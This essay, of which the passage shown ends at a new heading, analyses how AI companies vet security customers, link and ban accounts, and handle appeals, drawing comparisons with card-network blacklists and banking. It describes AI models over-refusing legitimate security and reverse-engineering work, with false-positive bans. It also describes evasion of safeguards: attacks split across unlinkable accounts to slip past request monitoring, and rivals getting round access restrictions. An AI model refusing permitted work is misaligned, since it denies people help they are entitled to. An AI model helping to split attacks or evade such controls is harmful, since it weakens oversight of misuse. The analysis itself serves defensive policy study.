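### The price of a new identity

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a 2026 study from Johns Hopkins University, Sun, Zhao and colleagues found that a provider cannot reliably stop harm by watching requests if someone spreads that harm across accounts the provider cannot link. Much therefore depends on whether the provider can link accounts, or at least make each new one expensive.

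Linking accounts and limiting the reuse of identity documents strengthen each other. Suppose a fake account costs $2 to set up. If the provider bans accounts one at a time, each ban costs the operator $2. If it links 5,000 accounts and bans them together, replacing them costs $10,000. If each account also needs a different person's identity document, at $50 each, replacing them costs $260,000. OpenAI's 90-day limit on reusing a document raises the cost of replacing accounts in this way.

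An intruder who needs three accounts would pay $156 at the same prices, which is trivial compared with a ransom. Raising the price far enough to deter the intruder would also drive away students and hobbyists.

Linking accounts can still catch an intruder who reuses a card, a device or a set of attack instructions. An intruder who changes all three looks like a new customer, but if they have used another company's service, that company may have a detail that connects them to the banned account.

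### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

Payment companies have pooled information about terminated merchants for decades. Mastercard requires every acquirer to search MATCH, the shared list of these merchants, before signing a new one. When either side ends a contract and the acquirer has reason to believe that one of 11 listed grounds applies, the acquirer must add the merchant to MATCH within five days.

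The reasons for listing a merchant vary a lot in seriousness. They include illegal transactions, identity theft, insolvency, breaches of Mastercard's rules and failure to meet its data-security standard. Another is having too many disputes, which means that over three months they exceed 1.5% of the merchant's sales and total at least $5,000. A shop that makes 2,000 sales of $160 in that time reaches the threshold with 32 disputes. If its acquirer then drops it, the shop goes on the same list as a front company for stolen cards, though under a different reason code.

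The search compares business names, addresses, phone numbers, tax numbers, websites and details of up to five owners. One shared detail, such as a phone number, is enough to return a possible match. The search also finds names that sound or look alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ" or "Lee" and "Li". This catches merchants who change a few letters of a name, but it also returns unrelated merchants with similar names, so the acquirer has to check whether the result is the right merchant. The acquirer can also receive an alert if another acquirer lists the merchant in the year after the search.

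A MATCH listing lasts five years. It is officially a warning, and Mastercard lets each acquirer decide whether to accept a listed merchant. But an acquirer that accepts one and then loses money will have trouble defending the decision, so many probably refuse.

The penalties also seem to encourage acquirers to list merchants in doubtful cases. Mastercard can charge an acquirer that fails to list a merchant, and the acquirer can also lose a claim brought by the merchant's next acquirer. An acquirer that leaves wrong information on the list can face a charge too, but only if somebody discovers the mistake.

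Chargebacks911, a company that advises on disputes, warns that merchants often learn of a listing only when it is too late. The acquirer must tell the merchant who made the listing and why, and must answer questions within seven days, but a merchant who doesn't know about the list is unlikely to ask. If EU data law protects the merchant, the acquirer must also give proper notice, for example by explaining that the end of a contract can lead to a listing.

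Removal is difficult because it depends mostly on the company that made the listing. Mastercard may delete an entry if the acquirer reports that it was a mistake or, for a data-security failure, if the merchant now meets the standard. A merchant correctly listed for a problem with disputes has no similar route to removal after fixing it. Mastercard (2025) says in a privacy notice that banks are responsible for the accuracy of what they enter, and that it redirects people's requests about their data to the relevant bank where appropriate.

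The Green Sheet, a trade publication for the payments industry, describes four wrongful listings that acquirers later withdrew. In the first case, a processor mistakenly froze two accounts and reopened them, but left the listings in place. In the second, the merchant's disputes had never reached Mastercard's threshold. In the third, the merchant had followed payment settings that its processor had approved. In the fourth, an acquirer listed the merchant for fraud when the real reason was public controversy. The cases show that acquirers made mistakes even where the rules set a numerical limit, but they came from lawyers who specialise in removals, so they don't show how common errors are.

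A mistaken entry can even harm a victim of fraud. When a criminal opens a merchant account in someone else's name, the acquirer lists it under identity theft, and the entry then contains an innocent person's details. Mastercard tells acquirers to take extra care with these entries because that person may know nothing about the fraud. AI companies would face the same difficulty with stolen keys and borrowed passports.

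### A consortium for cloud providers

Cloud providers also need to compare what they know about customers. Stojanovic and Cureton (2021), in *Abuse in the Cloud*, describe a phishing kit that used one company to send text messages, a second to host the fake login page and a third to process the stolen passwords. It then sent the passwords to free email accounts and stored them with a database company. Each company saw one fairly ordinary customer. Confidentiality terms in customer contracts made it harder for the companies to combine what they knew. Stojanovic and Cureton, who worked at the software company Salesforce, called for a centre where providers could share information about abuse.

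Under the proposed American cloud rule, membership of a consortium would have strengthened a provider's case for an exemption from identity checks. Kelly and Saade set out how such a consortium might operate. It would start with American cloud providers of all sizes, then admit reputable foreign providers and later security companies. Staff would begin by exchanging warnings and descriptions of attackers' methods, and engineers would then agree on common data formats. Members would connect their detection systems only in the final stage.

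For that stage, Kelly and Saade recommend federated learning, a way for several organisations to train one model without pooling their data:

1. A central server sends every member the same starting model.
2. Each member trains the model on its own records of abusive and honest accounts.
3. The members send back the model's adjusted weights, the numbers that determine how much each signal counts, and keep the customer records.
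4. The server combines the weights and sends out the improved model, and the process repeats until further rounds make little difference.

Members can combine the weights by taking an average that gives more influence to those with more data. If a provider with 3,000 cases gives a signal a weight of 2, and a provider with 1,000 cases gives it a weight of 4, the combined weight is (3,000 × 2 + 1,000 × 4) ÷ 4,000, or 2.5. The smaller provider learns from cases it has never seen, and neither provider reveals a customer's name.

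The weights can reveal something about the records used to train the model. Members could add random noise to the weights, which protects customers but may make the model less accurate. They could also encrypt the weights so that the server can combine them without reading them.

Federated learning could help a provider recognise combinations of signals that tend to indicate abuse, but unlike MATCH, it would not show that another company had banned a particular customer. A returning abuser who behaves differently could go undetected. But because nobody would be listed by name, a mistake about one person would have little effect on that person elsewhere.

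Mistakes could still spread through the model. Attackers who controlled a member could train its copy on false examples, so that everyone's model learned to ignore their methods. The model might also attribute an attack to the wrong group when one attacker imitates another. Kelly and Saade want members to consider whether each alert should include an explanation and a confidence level, but they acknowledge that the outputs of machine-learning systems are notoriously hard to explain. A customer who asked why an account was restricted might get no useful answer.

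They advise against making government agencies standing members of the consortium. If providers routinely passed customer information to the government, a court might treat them as agents of the state, and constitutional limits on searches and American communications privacy laws would then apply. They recommend a separate channel for specific, credible reports of abuse. The consortium remains a proposal attached to a rule that never became final, so no results show whether it would catch more abusers.

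### What AI companies share

AI companies already share some information, mostly about particular operations. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators of the distillation campaigns with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Technical indicators are details such as a domain name or internet address that an operation used.

The dating-app fraud shows why this helps. Besides Claude, the studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for paid human workers and produce profile pictures, so each AI company saw only its own part of the operation, as with the phishing kit. Anthropic gave the other AI companies the details relevant to them and told Apple and Google which publishers were behind the apps. It also published some of the domains and app identifiers so anyone could check for them.

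Companies also inform governments. Besides Anthropic's letter to the Senate committee, Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Such letters may influence export policy, but sending indicators to another provider is more useful for getting accounts closed, because a congressional committee can't close them.

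Indicators lose value quickly, because an operator can register a new domain in minutes and an old internet address may pass to a stranger. They also identify equipment, so they help less when a banned person returns with a new laptop and connection. A list of banned customers would stay useful for longer. Anthropic says it shares indicators and details of specific cases, but it doesn't mention a list like MATCH.

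### The danger of a common blacklist

A shared list of banned customers would prevent someone banned by one company from starting again at another with a clean record. It would be especially useful against people who use several services at once. But if one company banned a customer by mistake, the other companies using the list would repeat that mistake.

Suppose four companies each wrongly ban 1 honest customer in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent. Without a shared ban list, a developer who uses all four has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing any particular service and will almost never lose all of them. If every company automatically enforces the others' bans, a single mistake cuts the developer off from all four, and the chance of that is about 4 in 10,000. Someone whose job depends on coding agents could then be unable to work until they persuaded the company that made the mistake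 to correct it, so appeals would matter much more than they do when another provider is available.

A list of names would also work worst against the criminals it was meant for, because they can buy another identity. An honest person listed by mistake has only one identity, so a list of payment cards, devices and attack instructions would do them less lasting damage. However, abusers could replace these details more cheaply than an identity.

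Some of this harm is avoidable. Companies could list only confirmed and serious abuse, delete entries after a fixed period and leave out accounts that an intruder had taken over. Each company could treat an entry as a reason for an extra check, as is formally the case with MATCH, and make its own decision. Experience with MATCH suggests companies would also need to tell people when they are listed and penalise careless entries at least as firmly as missing ones.

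Privacy law would require some of these precautions. The EU rules that Mastercard passes on to acquirers require a company to have a valid legal reason for sharing personal data and to tell the people concerned. An AI company might resist explaining a listing in detail, since the explanation could show an abuser what gave them away.

Competition law generally allows companies to exchange warnings about fraud more readily than to agree on whom to refuse. This would be awkward for a list that grew out of the distillation cases, because it would name competitors of the companies that wrote it. A developer excluded for copying could argue that its rivals had organised a boycott. Evidence of stolen cards and fake accounts would weaken that argument, provided someone other than the rivals could examine it.

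## Extra checks for security work

A coding service can't see the contract that makes a penetration test lawful, so OpenAI and Anthropic look for other evidence about the tester. Both give ordinary accounts limited help with dual-use requests and give more help to customers who pass extra checks. Most customers never need the checks, because anyone can use the ordinary models to review and patch their own code.

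### How banks and card networks treat risky customers

Banks apply enhanced due diligence to customers whose position or business makes financial crime more likely. When a bank opens an account for a foreign minister, for example, it asks where the minister's money came from, gets a senior manager's approval and monitors the account more closely afterwards. Most ministers are honest, but banks check all of them because the position gives them opportunities to take bribes.

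Card networks require extra checks for certain types of business, even when the merchant has a clean record. Mastercard makes acquirers register merchants that sell gambling, pornography, tobacco or prescription drugs online, and an acquirer that signs up an online casino needs evidence that the casino can legally take bets.

Penetration testers, like casinos, need permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. A payment acquirer can look up a casino's government licence, but most countries don't license penetration testers, so AI companies have to rely on identity documents, professional certificates and past work.

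Mistakes also have different consequences. A bank that wrongly approves a minister gives them an ordinary account, whereas an AI company that wrongly approves an attacker gives them a more dangerous service than they could get without applying.

### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described the programme as a pilot. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative.

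The programme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for mostly defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for more aggressive work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). OpenAI accepts individual applications only for Blue.

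An individual goes through these steps:

1. The applicant takes out a paid plan and turns on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key.
2. Persona, the verification firm that Anthropic also uses, checks a government identity document and other evidence, such as the security of the applicant's device.
3. The applicant explains the professional purpose of the work.
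4. OpenAI reviews the application and decides whether to approve it.
5. The approved member switches Daybreak on for the requests that need it.

The identity check mainly hinders people who open accounts to do harm, though a straw buyer can still pass it. A member's stated purpose is weak evidence at first, since the GTG-1002 spies also claimed to be testing defences. OpenAI can later compare that purpose with what the member does, which is the best chance of catching a real customer who turns to misuse. OpenAI also forbids members to resell access, which gives it grounds to remove a reseller but doesn't help it find one.

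### What the passkey protects

OpenAI said individual members must sign in with a hardware-backed passkey from September 1, 2026, though its help page later gave existing members until October 1. A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password. A thief can't remotely copy a passkey stored on a physical device, and a fake login page can't capture it because it works only on the genuine website. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, points out that this also makes compromised accounts harder to resell.

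The passkey protects members from account theft, but it doesn't stop a dishonest member, who can sign in with their own key or send it to a buyer. It may not stop malware that copies a session after the member has signed in, which thieves have used against Claude users. It also doesn't protect an API key, which a program uses without anybody signing in. OpenAI therefore also checks that API requests to GPT-6 Cyber, a model that requires separate approval, come from approved internet addresses.

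Organisations follow a different process. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced that an organisation could simply attest that its own sign-in system resists phishing.

### What approval changes

The May announcement also shows how OpenAI's models responded to related requests at three levels of access. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user asked for a test against a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the attack. The request named the website but gave no evidence that its owner had agreed, so OpenAI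 was relying on its checks of the customer.

In August, OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as linking several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses nearly all of these requests. Blue should help more with routine defensive work, which this test didn't cover.

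An independent penetration tester can't apply for Red, so the programme offers little help with the most advanced part of the job. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models.

### Losing access

A member who turns off Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose approval. Fixing the problem doesn't restore approval. The member must apply again and repeat the identity check, and OpenAI may still refuse. Support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

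Members have also lost access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI removed some people from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised, but told them to reapply under the current requirements and did not guarantee approval. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that five researchers told the news site TechCrunch they had lost access, probably because of the same fault.

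### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had a single level. In a September approval email, Anthropic told one customer that it would no longer block basic penetration testing and bug-bounty work by default (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a developer describes getting approval within a few days but still being unable to use Claude to write ransomware.

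On October 6, 2026, Anthropic split the programme into three tiers. The table follows the company's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
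| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic attributes the longer wait for Red Team Access to high demand. While they wait, applicants can use a lower tier if they qualify. Applicants who are refused keep their ordinary access and can reapply after seven days.

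To get Defense Access, an individual must pass Anthropic's usual identity check and describe the work. Red Team Access requires much more. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent CVE credit (public recognition for finding a flaw). A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

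The one-year rule stops people from applying with a newly created company. But people can buy older companies, so the evidence of real work matters more. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

In-house testing teams must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This requirement comes closest to solving the problem of permission, but it still relies on the applicant's promise about future tests.

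Anthropic's rules do more to protect API keys than OpenAI's passkey rule does. Keys used for Defense Access must expire within seven days, and Anthropic will ban them from that tier starting December 15, 2026. Customers in the two higher tiers must already turn off API keys in Anthropic's developer console. The ban matters more than the seven-day limit because an intruder may need a stolen key for only a few hours.

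By default, Anthropic allows approved customers to work only on their own systems, to limit resale. A security firm needs separate approval to serve clients. Under the managed-service option, the clients receive finished reports or patches but do not use the model themselves.

Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring to guard against dishonest members. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. Every tier still prohibits extortion and attacks that knock services offline, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations.

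### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic initially withheld Claude Mythos, its most capable model for security work, from the public. In April 2026 it gave a small group of organisations a preview, called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Willison expected similar abilities to spread soon.

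Anthropic chose partners based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that the expansion would bring the total to around 200 organisations, with partners in more than 15 countries.

Fake customers have almost no chance of getting access when a model is offered only to a short list of well-known organisations. Attackers can still use stolen access or dishonest employees, and both are more valuable to them when the model is scarce. The Verge Today's *Openai daybreak security ai* reports that at least a few unauthorised parties got into Mythos even though access was restricted.

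In August, Anthropic began letting some business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model. This approach requires less trust in each customer, though an attacker could also use the list of flaws if the code belongs to somebody else or runs on other people's computers.

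Until October, only some vetted American organisations could use the later Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Anthropic then opened it to all three tiers, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individuals can therefore apply for a model that Anthropic considered too risky for general release six months earlier, although they get only the defensive tier's reduced safeguards.

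Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the restriction prevented independent experts from checking Anthropic's claims. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she points out that the company published no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. The objection is strong because Anthropic could have given independent evaluators access without releasing the model to everyone.

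In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that such restrictions can work for long. He argues that any American lead amounts to only a few months, and cites a Czech company, Aisle, that reproduced Mythos's vulnerability findings with a smaller, cheaper model. A few months could still help somebody maintaining a web browser, and Anthropic presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders.

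### Who benefits and who is left out

One reason to vet users is that blanket restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. To see how much vetting could help defenders, and how much it could also help attackers, suppose 900 security professionals and 100 attackers each send one advanced request, and vetting approves 80% of the professionals and 5% of the attackers. The table applies the completion rates from OpenAI's August test, which were 1.5% for the standard model and 95% for the specialised one.

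| Who gets the specialised model | Professionals helped | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | about 14 | 1 or 2 |
| Approved applicants | about 687 | about 6 |
| Everybody | 855 | 95 |

Far fewer attackers get help under vetting than under open access, but about four times as many as if everybody were refused. An approved attacker may also be harder to notice, because the account is meant for writing exploits. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes its checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI relies on them in combination with its other safeguards.

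The approval rates in this example are invented, because neither company seems to have published how many applicants it has refused or how many members it has removed for misuse. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026) reported thousands of members across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Those figures show that the programme is fairly large, but not how well OpenAI selects its members.

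Vetting also makes members more accountable, because if one attacks a hospital, the company has a verified name and a record of what that person or firm promised. This should deter a consultant, who has a career to lose, more than it deters a foreign spy.

The main objection is that the checks favour people with recognised employers, even though a job in security is weak evidence of good intentions. Both companies reserve their most permissive tiers for organisations, so an excellent independent researcher gets less help than a mediocre employee of an approved firm. Students have fewer certificates and past clients to show, and OpenAI rejects anyone under 18.

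Organisations are preferable for some practical reasons, since they can check their employees' backgrounds, control the devices they use and name somebody who approves each test. A freelancer can't do all of this alone. But a CVE credit, which Anthropic accepts from firms, would be equally good evidence of an individual's skill and responsible work.

An applicant's location can matter more than its skill. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed as a possible reason for refusal the risk that an organisation's government could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a non-US electricity company's ability to test its own grid with Claude depends partly on that government. Vetting also doesn't protect approved users from political decisions.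 When the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Anthropic is more careful with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes. OpenAI, by contrast, counts defence and law-enforcement organisations among its approved users.

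OpenAI has responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that it wants clear, objective criteria. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". However, its current criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is a matter of judgement and favours a large security vendor over somebody who protects one small charity.

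OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which may help some smaller defenders. Priority goes to groups such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Smaller organisations can also hire an approved consultancy or security vendor, though OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that the consultancy keeps control of the model. Neither arrangement helps an independent penetration tester much, and the tester may be competing with that consultancy for the same client.

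## Wrongly flagged customers, graduated penalties and appeals

When abuse is rare, even a good detector mostly flags honest customers. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, so it flags 950 abusers and 9,990 honest customers. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is 950 ÷ 10,940, or 8.7%. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten honest customers for every abuser.

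A second check can remove most wrong flags. In the same example, investigators review every flagged account and keep 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Abusers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| After the second check | 855 | about 200 | about 81% |

Having investigators check the flagged accounts lets 95 abusers go, in addition to the 50 the detector missed. At ten minutes per account, checking all 10,940 would also take one person about a year.

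The second check works this well only if it uses evidence that the detector didn't have. An investigator who looks again at the same VPN and foreign card will tend to repeat the detector's mistake. If the check removed only half of the wrong flags, precision would rise to about 15%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% false-positive rate for the first detector, because it flags only 1% of honest customers. But its precision also depends on the share of accounts that are abusive. If 1 account in 100 were abusive, its precision would be 49%, and if 1 in 10,000 were, just under 1%. A provider that doesn't know this share has to examine a sample of flagged accounts to estimate the detector's precision.

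Small error rates also add up over time. If the detector runs every month and its mistakes fall on different people at random, an honest customer has about an 11% chance of being wrongly flagged within a year. The second check lowers that chance to about 0.24%, but about 2,400 people would still be wrongly flagged.

### Error rates in banking and domain names

Banks' monitoring software raises an alert when a payment fits a pattern of money laundering. An analyst then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 reports, about one for every 25 alerts.

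A report only means that an analyst found the activity suspicious, so the other 96% of alerts aren't necessarily false positives, though people in the industry often call them that. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The share of alerts that were right could be much lower than 4%, or somewhat higher if analysts dismissed some that were right. The institute also wants lighter reporting duties, so it has a reason to emphasise wasted work. An alert does little damage by itself, because the customer normally never hears about it.

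A closed account does more damage. In de-risking, a bank drops or refuses a whole category of customers, such as charities working in war zones or small money-transfer firms, instead of judging the risk of each one. Banks have an incentive to do this because a small charity brings in modest fees, while a single missed case of terrorist financing could bring a large fine.

The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Many of those closures followed suspicious activity by the individual customer, so they weren't all de-risking. In Britain, banks closed about 45,000 accounts over financial crime concerns in 2016–17 and about 343,000 in 2021–22, according to Financial Conduct Authority data. Neither set of figures shows how many of the customers were honest, and banks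 rarely find out after closing an account.

Nobody seems to have published a rate of mistaken suspensions for domain names. The nearest figure comes from the Dutch registry's identity checks, which 22 of 466 flagged registrants passed. A single mistaken suspension can do a lot of damage. In February 2011, American authorities seized the domain mooo.com in a child pornography investigation. According to the news site TorrentFreak, about 84,000 websites shared the domain, and their visitors saw a notice about child pornography instead. In April 2025, the registry for .us mistakenly took down zoom.us, which interrupted Zoom's video service for almost two hours. Zoom blamed a miscommunication between its registrar and the registry.

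### Bans over reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by taking it apart. In autumn 2026, the tool Reverse Engineer Anything made this easy for software. It let Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, decompile a device's programs, which means turning machine code back into something a person can read. People used it to remove advertising from televisions they owned and to revive gadgets whose makers had abandoned them. Attackers also decompile programs to look for flaws.

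Koebler's *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (2026) collects complaints from users who ran into blocks. Claude Code refused to decompile programs for some of them. Some Codex users reported warnings or restrictions, and one who had worked on Samsung televisions reported a ban for "cyber abuse". VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first report of a Codex ban to October 12. The owner of the account used for the Samsung work estimated the loss at about $500 and denied ever looking for vulnerabilities. Another developer received a warning after a security review of their own code.

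These reports come from the users themselves, and outsiders can't see what else they did with the agent. But OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni posted on October 26 that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that Codex users were free to reverse engineer and that a fix was coming. His post is good evidence that OpenAI's system produced false positives, though it doesn't establish that any particular ban was wrong. As of November 10, OpenAI had not disclosed how many accounts were affected or whether it would restore them.

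Koebler suspects the AI companies are protecting device makers from their own customers, but the evidence for that motive is thin. Matt Brown, a penetration tester whom VPNLab quotes, found that every block he saw fell under the "cyber" category. He thinks the filters err on the strict side because the AI companies are under pressure not to help criminals. Koebler also counts the closure of Decomp.wtf, a decompiling tool, among the signs of a crackdown, but the tool's author attributed the closure to objections from other people who decompile games.

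Anthropic's response to the same kind of work penalized users less. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* that when a classifier flags a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity matter, Claude Code runs it again on the older Opus 4.8. The session then stays on the older model until the user switches back. A hobbyist flagged by mistake temporarily gets a weaker assistant but keeps the account.

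### Bans after a Russian passport

The complaints about passports are harder to judge. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026), several people say Anthropic banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published policy restricts service by country and region and doesn't mention citizenship.

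If the passport alone caused the bans, Anthropic was applying a rule it had not published. But the users can't know what caused them. The user in Georgia shared a letter in which Anthropic wrote that automated systems had found many signals of violations and that its staff had confirmed them, but the letter did not name any violation. The signals could have included use from Russia through a VPN, which other users had reported being blocked for earlier in October.

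In April, an Anthropic spokesperson said its identity checks were limited to a small number of cases of potentially fraudulent or abusive activity (Business Today, 2026). If that was still true in October, the people who reported bans were already under suspicion before they showed a passport, and their bans may have had little to do with nationality. Some users with Chinese passports passed the check even though Anthropic doesn't serve China, so citizenship of an unsupported country doesn't always lead to a ban.

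Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its article on October 29. The company could settle the question without revealing its signals by stating whether it treats a passport as evidence of where somebody lives. If it had already done so, the New Zealand user could have sent a visa with the passport.

### Google and the fear of losing everything

On November 28, a developer called Noah posted that Google had disabled his account while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, the company's agentic coding service. Millions of people saw the post, and many concluded that they could lose their email, photos and files for breaking a coding tool's rules. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google restored the account within a day.

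Google called the suspension a mistake by the automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and denied that it had anything to do with AI. Google said it usually warns people who break the rules of Antigravity or Gemini, then removes their access to that one service. A second developer, Ed Andersen, complained that a frozen payments account had also stopped his advertising income and YouTube earnings. He did not claim to have lost his whole Google account, though many people who shared his post assumed he had.

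Google then reworded Antigravity's terms. The old version allowed Google to suspend or terminate a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts", but did not make clear whether the rest of the user's Google account was at risk. The new terms limit the penalty to Antigravity, rule out any effect on the wider Google account and promise a way to appeal (Sharma, 2026, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*).

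The promise covers only violations of the coding tool's rules. Noah lost his account because of the anti-hijacking systems, so the new terms would not have protected him. Google's decision to let more people verify account ownership by text message addresses the cause more directly. Sharma points out that Noah also had a viral post and a reply from someone at Google DeepMind, whereas most people in his position have only the appeal form.

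In February 2026, Google cut off developers who had routed their Antigravity subscriptions through OpenClaw, a third-party agent. Some were paying $250 a month, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that they got no warning emails. Google said it had restricted only Antigravity, but some users reported losing access to Gemini CLI, another coding tool, and at least one showed an email about a disabled Google account. The email did not mention OpenClaw, so it does not prove a connection.

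Google's detection was probably accurate in most of these cases, because over 90% of the traffic on many of the accounts came through outside tools. The problem was the penalty, because some users complained that the terms had not clearly ruled out OpenClaw, and a warning would have let them know to stop. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* announced an automated unban for everyone affected. Google kept the rule but named the forbidden tools, and by December it allowed some of the uses that had been unclear.

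### Counts of bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes figures on bans every six months. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and, in its latest figures, 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The table adds the periods in between, from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
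|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. These figures could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in its larger campaign or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

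In the latest numbers, about one in ten appeals succeeded, a rate that could reflect harsh reviewers or dishonest applicants. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, concluded from these numbers that appealing is practically useless. It assumed that most people who appeal are serious users. Some surely are, but an operator with thousands of fake accounts can also appeal in bulk, since submitting the form is free.

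The number of wrongful bans is just as uncertain. If every wrongly banned customer appealed and every review was correct, there were 42,000 wrongful bans, and 99.6% of all bans were right. But there were only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as reviewers found the appealed ones to be, the number would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, because people who run disposable accounts have little reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having fresh reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed.

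None of these figures separates Claude Code from the chat website, or bans for hacking from bans for living in an unsupported country. They also omit customers whom Anthropic only warned or restricted, so they can't show how often it uses a milder penalty.

### Choosing a penalty

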